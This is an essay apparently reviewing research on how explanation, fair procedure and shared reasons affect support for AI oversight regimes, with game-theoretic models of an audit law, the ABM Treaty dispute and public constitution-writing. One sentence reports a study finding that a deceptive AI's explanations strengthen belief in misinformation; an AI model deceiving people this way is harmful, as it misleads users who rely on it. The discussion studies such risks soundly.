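Neither explanation reliably made people more accurate. The experiment could have missed a real benefit, since its results are compatible with the right explanation multiplying the odds of a correct answer by anything from about 0.7 to 2.3. The right explanation made people more confident (p = .002), and the mismatched one probably did too (p = .051), with no reliable difference in confidence between the two. People's confidence is therefore a poor guide to whether an explanation has helped them.

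*Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) found that explaining a system's suggested rotas did not significantly change how often people accepted the suggestions or how confident they were in their decisions. Still, participants welcomed the explanations, and several said the explanations made them more willing to follow the system's advice. Those who found the system easier to understand also trusted it more (r = .71). The paper suggests that people took the explanations as reassurance rather than examining them as evidence.

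Explanations do not always produce trust. In *Evaluating Human Trust in LLM-Based Planners* (2025), a preliminary study, people did not trust a planning system more when it explained its plans, as long as the plans were equally good. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), people looking for health information learned how language models work. This had no significant effect on their general trust in the models under the main test (p = .071), although a second test gave p = .046. Any effect is probably small.

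Explanations can also persuade people to accept wrong answers, which is more worrying. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) examined the step-by-step reasoning that some language models write before they answer. People who saw it tended to be more confident in the answers, so they were good at recognising correct answers but poor at detecting mistakes. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports that explanations from a deceptive system can also strengthen people's belief in misinformation.

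People can also come away thinking they understand more than they do. Aslanov (2025), in *Fulfilling Curiosity with AI*, reports that talking to ChatGPT increases this illusion of explanatory depth. Even knowing that experts understand something may have this effect. Yılmaz describes experiments in which people rated their own understanding of an unfamiliar phenomenon higher when they heard that scientists understood it. The effect disappeared when they heard that they could not access the scientists' explanation. A patient who knows that an auditor has examined a model might therefore feel that she partly understands it herself, especially if the auditor's report is public online, even if she never opens it.

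These studies measure trust in a system's answers, and someone can distrust a chatbot but support the body that oversees it, or the reverse. Still, the studies give a regulator a reason not to judge its public explanations by asking whether people liked them.

### Being treated fairly

The psychologist Tom Tyler has studied why people accept decisions by the police and the courts. His work suggests why an explanation might increase acceptance even if people learn little from it. In 1984 he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago by telephone, and a year later he interviewed 804 of them again. In *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he reports that their views of the authorities depended more on whether they thought the procedure was fair than on whether they got what they wanted. They cared whether they could give their side and whether the official seemed honest, unbiased and polite. Those who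 saw the authorities as legitimate were also more likely to say they obeyed the law.

On this view, giving someone a reason is partly a way of showing respect. If an auditor halts a developer's model and sends a one-line notice, the developer may feel that nobody considered its case. If the auditor instead goes through the evidence in a meeting, the decision could be easier to accept, even for an executive who doesn't follow the statistics.

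Interviews can't prove that fair treatment makes people more likely to obey the police, because people who already like the police may both remember them as fair and obey them more. Researchers later ran experiments. In Queensland, officers followed a script meant to be fair and respectful at half of 60 roadside breath-testing operations, and drivers stopped at that half came away with somewhat better opinions of the police. A similar trial in Scotland found no improvement, and drivers who met officers using the new approach were, if anything, less satisfied. So fair treatment may matter a great deal even if it is hard to produce from a script.

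Giving people a say may make a procedure seem fairer to them even when they can't affect the result. In a 1990 experiment by Allan Lind and colleagues, some students could comment on a work target before the experimenter set it, some only afterwards, and some not at all. Those who commented afterwards thought the procedure less fair than those who commented beforehand did, but fairer than those who had no say did. An AI regulator could therefore win some acceptance by holding a public hearing after it had already decided, though the hearing would not make its decision more legitimate.

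### Knowledge of AI and support for regulating it

In a survey of 47 countries published in 2025 by the University of Melbourne and KPMG, about 70% of people thought AI needed regulation, and about half said they knew little about AI. So people don't have to feel well informed about AI to want rules for it.

In an April 2025 report, the Pew Research Center compared the views of the American public with those of more than a thousand AI experts. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. But 56% of the experts and 58% of the public thought the government was more likely to regulate AI too little than too much.

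Comparing these two groups can't show that knowledge makes no difference to support for regulation, because experts also differ from other people in income and job. Their knowledge could make them more aware of the dangers while their jobs make them more hopeful about AI, and the two effects could cancel out. They also know about the technology, which is different from knowing about the law.

People's support for a policy may depend as much on how much they think they know as on how much they actually know. *Examining the relationship between knowledge and attitude extremity on genetic engineering technology* (Min, Shen and Chu, 2021) describes an American study of genetically modified food in which the most extreme opponents knew the least but thought they knew the most. If the same is true of AI, a survey that asks people to rate their own knowledge could give the opposite result to one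 that tests it. Even a test would not show whether knowledge had changed people's views or strong views had discouraged them from learning.

A few experiments vary what people hear about AI. In a 2025 study of 10,800 people in the United States and Britain, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested whether headlines about AI wiping out humanity distract people from present harms such as bias and disinformation. The headlines made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about present harms. This is encouraging for a coalition between the two camps of AI policy researchers discussed earlier, since a campaign that stresses one danger need not reduce concern about the other. But the experiment measured concern, and someone can worry about a danger without thinking an auditor would reduce it.

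Deliberation comes closer to changing people's understanding. In 2023 Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab and Meta brought together more than 1,500 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss how AI chatbots should behave. Participants read background material, talked in small groups, put questions to experts, and answered the same survey before and after. Any change in their answers could be due to what they had learned, the experts' authority, the views of others in their group, or the pleasure of being consulted. Even comparing participants with a control group that did none of this could not separate those causes. The questions were also mostly about chatbots rather than who should oversee the companies that make them.

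### An experiment on the audit law

No published experiment appears to isolate the effect of understanding on support for AI oversight. Such an experiment would have to change how well people understand a regime while keeping everything else about the explanation the same, including any good or bad news it contains. If people support an auditor more after reading that it catches nine dangerous models in ten, they might be responding to the high success rate rather than to a better understanding of how the auditor works.

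Researchers could study this with two imaginary audit laws. One lets the auditor choose its own tests, while the other has a serious flaw because it lets the developer choose them. Each participant would be randomly assigned to one of the laws. Some would read a clear account of how the audits work, including who picks the tests. Others would read a text of the same length and tone that left out these details and said only that the auditor follows "a rigorous and independent process". A third group would read only the law's title.

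If the clear account works by improving people's understanding, it should raise support for the good law more than for the flawed one. If the clear account and the empty text both raise support for the two laws by the same amount, the clear account is only reassuring people. Afterwards, participants would rate their own understanding. Because such ratings are unreliable, they would also take a short test on a new case, such as whether a developer could get a dangerous model passed by avoiding questions about computer security. A second survey a month later would show whether any change in support had lasted.

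The experiment would have to be large. Suppose that after reading the clear account, 65% of people support the good law and 60% support the flawed one. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two levels of support. With 0.65 and 0.60 this comes to about 1,470. If only half as many people take in the clear account, the difference might shrink to 2.5 points, and each group would need about 5,950. For comparison, 47 people explained how policies work in the second experiment by Fernbach and colleagues.

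An experiment like this could measure the views of patients, nurses and voters, who are numerous and can answer a survey. It wouldn't reveal much about the developers, because there are too few of them to divide into random groups and their executives would probably not give their real views in a questionnaire. Researchers could survey several hundred engineers at these companies, but an engineer's opinion of an audit law is not the same as her employer's. To study the companies themselves, researchers would have to record what each one expects of the auditor before its first audit and check which still support the law afterwards.

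## Will the agreement last once the parties learn more?

A developer that backed the audit law because it expected to pass could turn against the law if its models kept failing, which would show that it had been wrong about them. It might also still think the law was right but begin to suspect that rivals were hiding their worst models from the auditor, putting honest companies at a disadvantage. Audit results can settle doubts about the developer's own models, but they don't help much with suspicions about rivals, because a hidden model is never audited.

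### Three halts or eleven passes

In the earlier example, the developer put the chance of a pass at 0.9 and the safety group put it at 0.2. How quickly audits would change these forecasts depends on how firmly each side holds its own. Suppose the developer is as confident as if it had already seen nine passes and one halt, and the group as if it had seen two passes and eight halts. Each side then adds every new result to its count. After s passes and h halts,

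developer's estimate = (9 + s)/(10 + s + h)

group's estimate = (2 + s)/(10 + s + h).

The developer expects to gain from the original law only while its estimate is above 5/7, or about 0.71. Three halts in a row lower the estimate from 0.90 to 0.82, then 0.75, then 0.69, so the third halt ends the developer's support. The group expects to gain only while its estimate is below 3/5. Ten passes in a row raise its estimate to 12/20, which is exactly 3/5, and the eleventh raises it to 13/21, or about 0.62. The developer stops supporting the law much sooner because its starting estimate was not far above the minimum it needed.

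Real results would be mixed. If 65% of audits end in a pass, the law harms both sides on average. But if results arrive in exactly that proportion, the developer supports the law until about the 29th audit, and the group supports it until just after the 80th. For a company that releases four models a year, that is about seven years for the developer and twenty for the group. So a mistaken agreement can last a long time even when both sides count the results honestly. It can't last forever, because no pass rate suits both sides. An agreement on the amended law, with incident reports, has no such limit, because some pass rates do suit both.

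How firmly a developer holds its forecast matters as much as the forecast. A developer whose 0.9 is as firm as if it were based on 90 passes and 10 halts would change sides only after 27 halts in a row. The two developers would give the same number if asked for their forecasts.

This kind of counting assumes that each audit is like the last one, which the parties may well dispute. A developer that changes its training methods after a halt has a reason to discount that halt, and one that thinks the tests are faulty will blame the auditor. The group feared a pass because it thought three in four passed models would be dangerous. Eleven passes might convince it that the auditor has become too lenient, or that the models have improved. On the earlier figures for safe and dangerous passes, it still expects to benefit from the law after the eleventh pass if it now thinks that fewer than about 71%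 of passed models are dangerous, so a slightly better opinion of the auditor would be enough to keep its support.

### A power that nobody sees used

A false belief can also last because nothing happens to contradict it. Fudenberg and Levine (1993), in *Self-Confirming Equilibrium*, describe a situation in which each player does what is best given its beliefs about the others, and those beliefs are right about everything that happens. The beliefs may still be wrong about what would happen if someone acted differently, and repeating the same play would not reveal the error.

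Suppose the developer can spend 1 on extra care, which guarantees that its model will pass. It gains 2 from a pass and loses 5 from a halt, and it believes the auditor would catch a careless model 80% of the time. It therefore expects 2 − 1 = 1 if it takes care and 0.8 × (−5) + 0.2 × 2 = −3.6 if it doesn't. So it takes care, and every audit ends in a pass, as it predicted. But suppose the auditor would actually catch only 10% of careless models. Carelessness would then yield 0.1 × (−5) + 0.9 × 2 = 1.3 on average, which is more than 1. The developer would cut corners if it knew this, but it never submits a careless model, so it doesn't learn how often the auditor would catch one.

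This isn't a Nash equilibrium, in which each player's choice is the best reply to what the others would really do. Fudenberg and Levine claimed that a self-confirming equilibrium must have the same outcome as a Nash equilibrium if people's beliefs meet certain conditions. Kamada (2010) disproved the claim with a counterexample in *Strongly Consistent Self‐Confirming Equilibrium*.

Stakeholders could easily hold a belief like this about an auditor's power to halt releases. If the auditor never uses the power, the developer, the safety group and the public may all support the regime because they think it can halt a release when it can't. A court might suspend an order to halt one within a day, or the auditor's staff might lose their nerve.

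The mistake in the example does some good because it keeps the developer careful, but other mistakes do harm. A developer that expects the auditor to leak its secrets will hand over only what the law requires and never learn that the secrets would have been safe. A regulator who is sure that a halt would drive companies abroad will never order one, and so will never find out whether it would. *Self-confirming equilibrium and the Lucas critique* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2009) applies the idea to economic policy makers and calls such beliefs "superstitions".

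How long a superstition lasts depends partly on how many steps it takes to test it. The Code of Hammurabi settled some accusations by making the accused jump into a river, on the theory that the guilty were more likely to drown. If the theory had been that lightning strikes the guilty, the first unharmed thief would have cast doubt on it. The river theory could be tested only after someone committed a crime and was accused of it. Similarly, one carelessly built model might expose an auditor whose tests are poor. But the parties learn whether a court would enforce a halt only after a developer submits a bad model, the auditor catches it, and the developer refuses to stop.

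Sometimes a party can tell that a superstition is false without testing it. Dekel, Fudenberg and Levine studied players who use what they know about others' interests to predict how those others would respond to something that hasn't happened yet. A developer that knows the auditor depends on the laboratories for access to models might guess that the auditor would hesitate to halt one.

The planted-fault exercises suggested earlier would also show whether the auditor can catch faults. If it missed one, developers would have less reason to take care until the auditor improved. That is a real drawback, but it seems better to find the weakness in an exercise than to wait until a company that doubts the auditor takes advantage of it.

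### Doubts about everyone else

A party can be right about its own models and about the auditor and still abandon the agreement because it doesn't trust the other parties. Thrasher and Vallier (2015), in *The Fragility of Consensus*, represent this worry as an assurance game between two players, who stand for two parts of a population. Each player's own payoff is:

| | The other complies | The other doesn't |
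|---|---|---|
| Comply | 4 | 2 |
| Don't comply | 3 | 3 |

Both do best if both comply, and neither is tempted to cheat if it trusts the other. If q is the probability that the other player will comply, complying is better when

4q + 2(1 − q) > 3,

which means q must be more than one half. Below that, a player who fully accepts the agreement will still break it. Anyone who notices the breach then has a reason to lower their own q, so a little suspicion can spread.

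Thrasher and Vallier say that not complying is the "risk-dominant" choice, roughly the safer one when a player can't tell what the other will do. With these payoffs the two choices tie, since both are worth 3 at q = ½. But if complying alone is worth 0, not complying becomes risk-dominant, because complying is the better choice only when q is above three quarters. This is probably closer to the position of an AI developer, since a company that holds back a model while its rivals release theirs could lose most of its customers.

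Thrasher and Vallier criticize Rawls. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he expected citizens of a just society to trust each other because they shared certain moral ideals. He later decided this was unrealistic, since free people will disagree about such ideals. In his later work, citizens reassure one another by offering shared reasons when they argue, which shows that they accept the common principles. He at first wanted them to leave out their religious and philosophical reasons, but by 1997 he allowed such reasons as long as people added proper political ones "in due course".

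Thrasher and Vallier think this change made the reassurance much weaker because it added noise. Someone who hears a neighbour argue against abortion from scripture can't tell whether the neighbour accepts the shared principles and is only explaining them in religious language, or has rejected them.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 40% chance that a rival will comply with the audit law. If companies committed to complying cite shared reasons, such as public safety, three times as often as uncommitted ones do, then hearing the rival cite them raises the estimate to 67%, well above one half. But if many committed companies give reasons of their own, and uncommitted ones have learned to mention public safety, shared reasons might be only 1.2 times as common among the committed. The estimate would then rise to 44%. The comments on "Pacing the Frontier" have this problem, because people who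 wanted an immediate slowdown and people who did not yet see a need for one had signed the same sentence.

The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that a promise to comply proves little if a person who meant to break it would make the same promise. His point doesn't quite fit Thrasher and Vallier's table, where a player who breaks the agreement gets 3 whatever the other does and so gains nothing by lying. It fits AI companies better, because a company that secretly breaks the agreement benefits if its rivals slow down. If breaking the agreement were worth 3.5 when the other player complied, a player who planned to break it would have a reason to promise otherwise, and q would have to exceed two thirds.

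### What the experiments show

Some experiments that Thrasher and Vallier cite are encouraging. David Sally's 1995 review of studies from 1958 to 1992 found that people cooperated more if they could talk beforehand, although the benefit shrank over repeated rounds. Cristina Bicchieri found that talk helped more when it gave people a sense of belonging to a group. But in a 1997 experiment by Rick Wilson and Jane Sell, cooperation fell when players could make announcements before each round. Wilson and Sell concluded that the effect of talk depends on its setting, and it tended to work better face to face.

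Errors can also spread from person to person. In experiments that Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt published in 1997, people made decisions in turn, each with a private clue and a view of the earlier choices. Once the first few people had chosen the same way, it could be sensible for everyone after them to ignore a contrary clue and follow. Two misleading clues at the start could therefore lead the whole group to the wrong choice. David Porter and Vernon Smith produced price bubbles among traders in a laboratory, and further experience of the market did little to prevent them. If two respected developers left an audit scheme, others might similarly assume that the two knew something bad about it, even if each had left for a private reason.

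Thrasher and Vallier admit that the experiments on talk mostly involved small groups with little at stake, and they expect larger, more anonymous societies to do worse. A more serious problem is that much of this research used social dilemmas, such as games in which players contribute to a common pot. In a standard version of that game, a player does better by keeping the money whatever the others do, whereas in an assurance game, a player who trusts the others wants to comply. People who cheat in the first kind of game might comply in the second, so these studies show that talk can fail but not that it usually would.

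### Following a signal

Thrasher and Vallier's own solution is to rely less on what people say. Drivers at a crossroads without signs have to catch each other's eye, flash their lights and guess. With a traffic light, each driver only has to obey it and expect the others to do the same. Game theorists call the result a correlated equilibrium, and Thrasher and Vallier follow the economist Herbert Gintis in calling the light a "choreographer". They think that courts, legislatures, local laws and informal norms play the same part in politics. An AI regulator might do so by setting a day each quarter for every developer to hand over its new models. Developers could comply for different reasons, such as customers' expectations or moral conviction, without having to explain them.

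Rawls's defenders have a good reply. Klosko (2015) explains in *Rawls, Weithman, and the Stability of Liberal Democracy* that the assurance Rawls describes comes from public knowledge that citizens generally have an effective sense of justice. People acquire that knowledge over many years of living together, so the assurance does not depend on any single speech, and one confusing argument about abortion needn't destroy it. Paul Weithman adds that citizens have to give their public reasons only when somebody doubts them. Thrasher and Vallier largely accept his reading of Rawls.

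Thrasher and Vallier answer that even people with a strong sense of justice can come to doubt each other, and that watching others obey doesn't reveal why they obey. That is true, but it also counts against their own proposal, because a signal doesn't reveal why people obey either. Knowing why others obey helps to predict what they will do when circumstances change. For example, a driver who stops only because a police car is behind her may run the next red light.

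Their model also needs some shared beliefs. Drivers who expect others to ignore a traffic light have good reason to ignore it themselves, so everyone has to agree on what red means and expect the others to stop. One reviewer objected that arguments about a constitution won't reassure anyone unless people are committed to some common values. Thrasher and Vallier replied that people can share the practice of accepting the Supreme Court's rulings without sharing its reasoning. But they also say a society can become more just only if its people already regard some of these bodies as legitimate. So people have to agree on who decides and expect each other to obey, which is less than Rawls asked for but more than a traffic light seems to require. Courts have built up that expectation over centuries, while a new AI auditor would have to rely on the courts for it or develop it case by case.

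Penalties can help keep companies compliant. If the law fines a company more than 1 for breaking the rules, breaking them is worth less than 2, and complying is the better choice even for a company that expects to be the only one doing so. If inspectors catch only one cheat in four, the fine has to be more than 4. Rawls hoped that a just society would not need to depend on force. Klosko argues that actual democracies have always combined willing support with coercion, and that Weithman is wrong to treat them as the only alternatives. An oversight regime could combine them too, but a fine only deters companies if they expect someone to find the hidden model.

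### The treaty that changed its meaning

Both kinds of doubt arose over the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1972 to limit defences against nuclear missiles. Article V banned the development, testing and deployment of such defences at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers. Another clause, Agreed Statement D, dealt with future systems "based on other physical principles", such as lasers. On the narrow reading, Article V applied to these systems too, so neither side could test an anti-missile laser in space. On the broad reading, both sides could develop and test one but could not deploy it without a further agreement.

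For thirteen years the choice of reading made no practical difference, because neither side had a laser it could put into orbit and both kept to the narrow reading. Then in 1983 President Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative, a research programme on missile defence that included weapons in space. On 6 October 1985 his national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, said on television that the treaty "approved and authorized" testing and development of the new technologies. McFarlane told Reagan in his *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs* (1985) that officials had found this interpretation while exploring the limits the treaty placed on their research.

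The Americans disagreed among themselves about what the Soviets had accepted in 1972. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation* records an argument in early 1987 between Paul Nitze, who had helped negotiate the treaty, and John Rhinelander, the delegation's former legal adviser. Rhinelander remembered the negotiators agreeing that Article V covered both current and new technologies. Nitze replied that the Soviet negotiator Viktor Karpov had said only that it covered "future systems", which could have meant better versions of the old rockets and radars. "No one thought of mirrors in space then," he said. Rhinelander and seven other members of the delegation signed a letter that March insisting that the Soviets had shared the narrow reading.

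Officially, the administration sided with Nitze. Reagan's directive *The ABM Treaty and the SDI Program* (1985) says that earlier American claims about the treaty had reflected "more our hopes for what could result from the Treaty" than what the two sides had agreed. Yet Moscow defended the reading it had supposedly never accepted. According to the State Department's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, Soviet spokesmen in 1986 stressed that Article V banned space-based systems whatever technology they used.

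If Reagan's officials were right, the United States had held a self-confirming belief for years. It thought the Soviet Union had agreed to ban space lasers, and nothing either country did could show otherwise until one of them wanted to test such a weapon. But the new interpretation was also very convenient for the administration. The National Security Archive's *The Secret History of The ABM Treaty, 1969-1972* quotes Reagan's explanation that the narrow reading, which kept the ban, could "interfere with and set us back in what we were trying to accomplish". A party that has come to dislike an agreement has a motive to conclude that the parties never really agreed. The understanding that Washington and Beijing reached in November 2026 about human involvement in military decisions would be even easier to dispute, because it has no published text.

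The treaty survived the dispute. The Soviet Union and several NATO allies objected to the broader interpretation. Reagan's directive called it "fully justified" but kept the research within the narrow one, although this took more time and money. Nitze noted in a later memorandum that the planners of a space experiment due early the next year had still designed it to fit the narrow interpretation. Other agreements suffered more. PIR Center's *Negotiations of the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty* (2024) calls missile defence the main reason the summits at Geneva in 1985 and Reykjavik in 1986 produced no agreement. The treaty to reduce long-range nuclear weapons was not signed until 1991, when the Soviets stated that it would last only if both sides kept to the 1972 treaty.

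According to Podvig's *A History of the ABM Treaty in Russia* (2000), the narrow reading won mainly because of the US Senate. Senators had approved the treaty on the narrow reading and did not want a president to change its meaning without their consent. Sam Nunn, who chaired the Senate's armed services committee, attacked the administration's legal case in 1987, and late that year Congress restricted tests that went beyond the narrow reading. The Clinton administration formally returned to the narrow reading in 1993. On Podvig's account, then, the Senate rescued an arms control agreement for a divergent reason, largely to protect its own powers.

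Each government also doubted that the other was complying. From 1983 the Americans complained about a large radar near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, which they said the treaty banned. The Soviets replied that it was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed, and made accusations of their own. Nitze warned in his *Memorandum From the Special Advisor to the President and Secretary of State*, written the day after McFarlane's television appearance, that the case against the radar relied on the purpose of the treaty as a whole. If Washington insisted on reading single clauses literally to allow its lasers, Moscow could do the same to keep its radar. In 1989 the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted that the radar broke the treaty.

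The case gives Thrasher and Vallier some support, since the two governments roughly coordinated their conduct for years while disagreeing about the rules and distrusting each other's motives. The treaty's text was the obvious signal for both to follow, but it failed as soon as they read it differently. Coordination then depended on their record of past conduct and the Senate's intervention, and the Senate could restrain only one side.

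Neither threat destroyed the treaty. Everyone agreed on what it banned by the time the United States left in June 2002. President George W. Bush had given the required six months' notice in December 2001 because he wanted defences against missiles from smaller states.

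## What makes a regime acceptable to parties with different reasons?

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty survived the dispute over space lasers partly because the US Senate wanted to protect its own powers. The developer and the safety group can't count on similar luck, so they would do better to agree at the start on who makes the rules, how to challenge a decision and when to reconsider the law. Scholars have proposed several designs for such an agreement, and a few organisations have tried parts of them.

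### Familiar bodies, plain reasons and a second look

In July 2026 Abiri set out three principles for making AI governance acceptable to the public. The first, integration, is to make rules through bodies whose authority people already recognise. For AI that a government uses, that means a statute or a regulator's formal rules. For a private company whose systems affect the public, it could mean an industry code that a regulator supervises. Whoever adopts the rules should explain the trade-offs, revise the rules on a schedule, and answer petitions to change them.

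Integration mainly helps people who rely on others' judgement. A nurse who can't assess the auditor's rules may know that an elected legislature passed them and that she can vote against its members. Integration also helps parties whose reasons differ, since the developer and the safety group can both accept the legislature's authority without accepting each other's arguments.

But people don't always trust the bodies with the best claim to make rules. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026), a report from a Swiss technical university, includes a survey of 734 residents of French-speaking Switzerland. It found that 57% had high trust in universities and research institutes to handle AI responsibly, compared with 42% for the Swiss authorities and 10% for technology companies. These figures are rough, because only about a tenth of the people invited answered.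 *Toward Representative AI Governance* (Rose, 2026) cites an American survey in which people trusted independent experts more than either the federal government or industry. An unelected panel of professors might therefore win more acceptance than a legislature.

Abiri's second principle, familiarity, is to publish rules and reasons in forms that people in a particular country already know how to use, such as a court's written judgment or a public hearing. In practice this means keeping a plain-language rulebook in one place, with a log of changes and advance notice of important ones. This addresses incomplete and mistaken reasons, since the Californian who thinks her state can already shut down a dangerous model could check the rulebook. Abiri warns that disclosure can reduce trust, for example if it shows that a body works badly and offers no plan for improving it. As with explanations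 of AI systems, it would be worth testing whether readers can apply the rulebook to a new case.

The third principle is contestation. People affected by a decision should be able to get an impartial body to reconsider it by a published deadline. That body needs the right to see the evidence, including information about the model, and the power to correct the decision. Its rulings should also lead to changes in the rules when the same problem recurs. Abiri cites Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions about what users may post, as a warning. The board has made those decisions more transparent, but it depends on Meta to provide data and act on its advice.

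Under the audit law, a developer could use this right to challenge a halt. The safety group should be able to challenge a pass, but this is harder to arrange because only the developer and the auditor have seen the model. A reviewer with access to both sides' evidence could catch mistakes that neither the group nor the nurse could find. Tom Tyler's work on the police gives some reason to think a fair hearing helps people accept a decision, though the later trials had mixed results and none concerned AI.

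### Could a bad regime satisfy all three?

By legitimacy Abiri means a belief among the people under a regime, so these principles aim at perceived legitimacy. A regime can satisfy them and still be unjust. Suppose a popular legislature orders the AI auditor to halt any model that will discuss the history of a persecuted minority. Most citizens recognise the legislature and understand the rule, which is short and clear. They can appeal to an honest tribunal, which overturns every halt where the model hadn't discussed that history. Members of the minority also get a prompt, polite hearing, but only on whether a model discussed their history.

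Abiri worries about what he calls legitimacy-washing, in which an organisation publishes policies and holds consultations that change nothing. He therefore also requires credible representation, reasons that ordinary people can understand, and review with real force. These conditions exclude a sham regime, but the legislature in the example isn't running one. To object to its rule, we need a view about what governments may not do to people, which the three principles don't supply.

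Contestation probably gives the most protection because it is the hardest of the three to fake. People who challenge rules have to win sometimes, and a court with the power to strike down rules could strike down this one. In the survey in China mentioned earlier, signs of fair treatment mattered more than orderly legal form, which suggests that contestation also does more to win acceptance.

### Keeping the losing argument in the text

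In *Living constitutions*, Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues (2026) propose a way to accommodate parties whose reasons differ. The paper covers AI constitutions, the written principles developers use to train a model, and particularly those for publicly backed national models such as a Danish one. These constitutions govern the behaviour of models rather than companies, but one could draft an oversight law in the same way.

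Each provision would be labeled settled, underdetermined, or contested. A provision is settled if the drafters agree on it after discussion, as they should on most. It is underdetermined if the text deliberately leaves a question open, such as how to reconcile different countries' laws when people use the model abroad. It is contested if people acting in good faith still disagree after informed discussion. The document includes a main version and at least one minority version of each contested provision, and records who proposed each version and why.

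The third label is meant to be rare, so anyone who wants it must show that the disagreement has survived informed discussion, belongs to a recognisable group rather than a few individuals, and concerns values rather than facts. At every scheduled review, the drafting committee reconsiders contested provisions and can settle them or promote a minority version. The same people draft both versions because the losing side might otherwise get the worse wording. Beltoft and colleagues compare the minority version to a dissenting opinion in a constitutional court, which later judges sometimes adopt. The record would also show whether one group kept losing.

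The dispute over whether "release" in the audit law covers a model that only the developer's staff use might have more than one reasonable position. An auditor has to act before the dispute is settled. Beltoft and colleagues suggest that a model could present all the reasonable positions, follow the main one by default, or pass the question to a human. An auditor must either halt a release or allow it, so it would have to follow the main position, and the minority position would matter mainly at the next review.

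The rule about facts also leaves out the disagreement over how often models would pass, which made the two parties' support for the audit law spurious. The law could address this disagreement separately by requiring each party to state its expected pass rate before the first audit, so that a later review could compare the forecasts with the results. The developer would have an incentive to sound confident in public, but it would at least have to explain itself if half its models failed.

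### What the simulation tested

Beltoft and colleagues simulated this process to test whether people acting in bad faith could ruin it. The simulation has 1,000 citizens and a 50-member committee, half developers and half citizens chosen by lot. In each of 100 rounds, 20 citizens propose a provision, and other citizens can claim that an existing provision deserves the contested label. Every provision is secretly either harmful or harmless. An honest committee member votes correctly on a proposal 85% of the time, a dishonest one votes the wrong way 95% of the time, and a provision needs half the votes to pass.

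The simulation varied the share of dishonest citizens from none to all, with 30 runs at each step. In a capture attack, dishonest citizens proposed harmful provisions, and in a dilution attack, they swamped the committee with false claims of disagreement. A run succeeded if at least 90% of the adopted provisions were harmless. At least 95% of runs succeeded when up to 55% of citizens were dishonest under capture, 80% under dilution, and 65% when dishonest citizens were split between the two.

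Median results understate the risk of failure. When 60% of citizens were dishonest and used capture, 98% of provisions were harmless in the median run, but 27% of runs failed. The committee kept the same members for a whole run, so an unlucky draw of members probably explains many of these failures. The committee was also overworked. Even when every citizen was honest, an average of 465 items were still waiting at the end, and only 77% of harmless proposals had made it into the text.

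These results assume that every developer is honest. When at least three quarters of citizens were dishonest and used mixed tactics, the median share of harmless provisions was zero if developers held a quarter of the seats, 58% if they held half, and 100% if they held three quarters. The paper acknowledges that giving developers so many seats would reduce citizens' real power.

For a body that oversees developers, the opposite case matters more, where all 25 developers are dishonest and all 25 citizens are honest. With the paper's voting figures, a harmful provision would get an average of 25 × 0.95 + 25 × 0.15 = 27.5 votes, which is enough to pass. A harmless one would get an average of 25 × 0.05 + 25 × 0.85 = 22.5, which is too few. A committee with this design would therefore usually adopt harmful provisions and reject harmless ones.

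Beltoft and colleagues say that their results depend heavily on the probabilities they chose. In their simulation, attackers don't coordinate and citizens don't belong to separate groups. They also didn't train a model on the result. The scheduled reviews only reconsider whether a disagreement is genuine, so they never repeal a harmful provision. Most importantly, nobody in the simulation accepts or rejects the finished document. The simulation therefore provides no evidence about whether people who lose an argument will stay in the process if the text records their position, which is the proposal's main promise.

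### Asking the public

These designs all need some way to find out what the public thinks. *Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) offers the most ambitious one, in which the public would help write a constitution that binds every large AI model in a country. The government would first teach people about AI and then collect their views through hearings and online consultations. A smaller group of experts, officials and representatives would draft the text in private, so they could compromise, and the public or an elected body would vote on it. An AI court would hear complaints and build up precedents. The law would punish companies that didn't train their models on the constitution, or shield those that did from some liability.

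Nobody has tried this, and Abiri calls it a thought experiment. He points out that a small country might struggle to make a global company comply, and that American courts might treat the requirement as compelled speech. Retraining a model also costs so much that a court's ruling would mostly affect the next model.

Anthropic ran a much smaller process in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit. The invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" (Anthropic, *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process*, 2023). *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) reports that the participants were 1,002 American adults, roughly representative in age, gender, income and region. The researchers told them that their answers would become rules for training a chatbot, and that the aim was for it to behave in line with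 the public's values. Participants voted on one another's suggestions and added 1,127 of their own, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, abuse and anything they thought the training could not achieve.

The organisers screened out people who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. The filter made the answers more usable but excluded the people whose reasons were most incomplete.

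The researchers then sorted participants into two groups with different voting patterns and scored each suggestion by multiplying the shares of the two groups that agreed with it. If 90% of one group and 80% of the other agreed, the score was 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. This would have just missed the cut-off of 0.723, which the researchers chose so that the public's list would contain as many ideas as Anthropic's own. The scoring stopped the larger group from outvoting the smaller one, so *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) is slightly unfair when it describes the process as a kind of majority rule. But the scoring did little for minorities within a group. If 50 of the 386 people in the smaller group rejected a rule that everyone else accepted, the rule would still have scored 0.87.

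The method behind the public's constitution keeps only the statements that both groups already like. Anthropic gives two examples of statements that were left out, one putting the common good above individual rights and the other putting individual liberty above collective welfare. The constitution doesn't mention this disagreement, which Beltoft and colleagues would have recorded as contested.

Huang and colleagues trained two small models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias than the other on all nine social dimensions they tested and did about as well at language and mathematics. They didn't directly measure whether either model followed its constitution, and they didn't test whether the public was more willing to accept a model trained on the public's rules.

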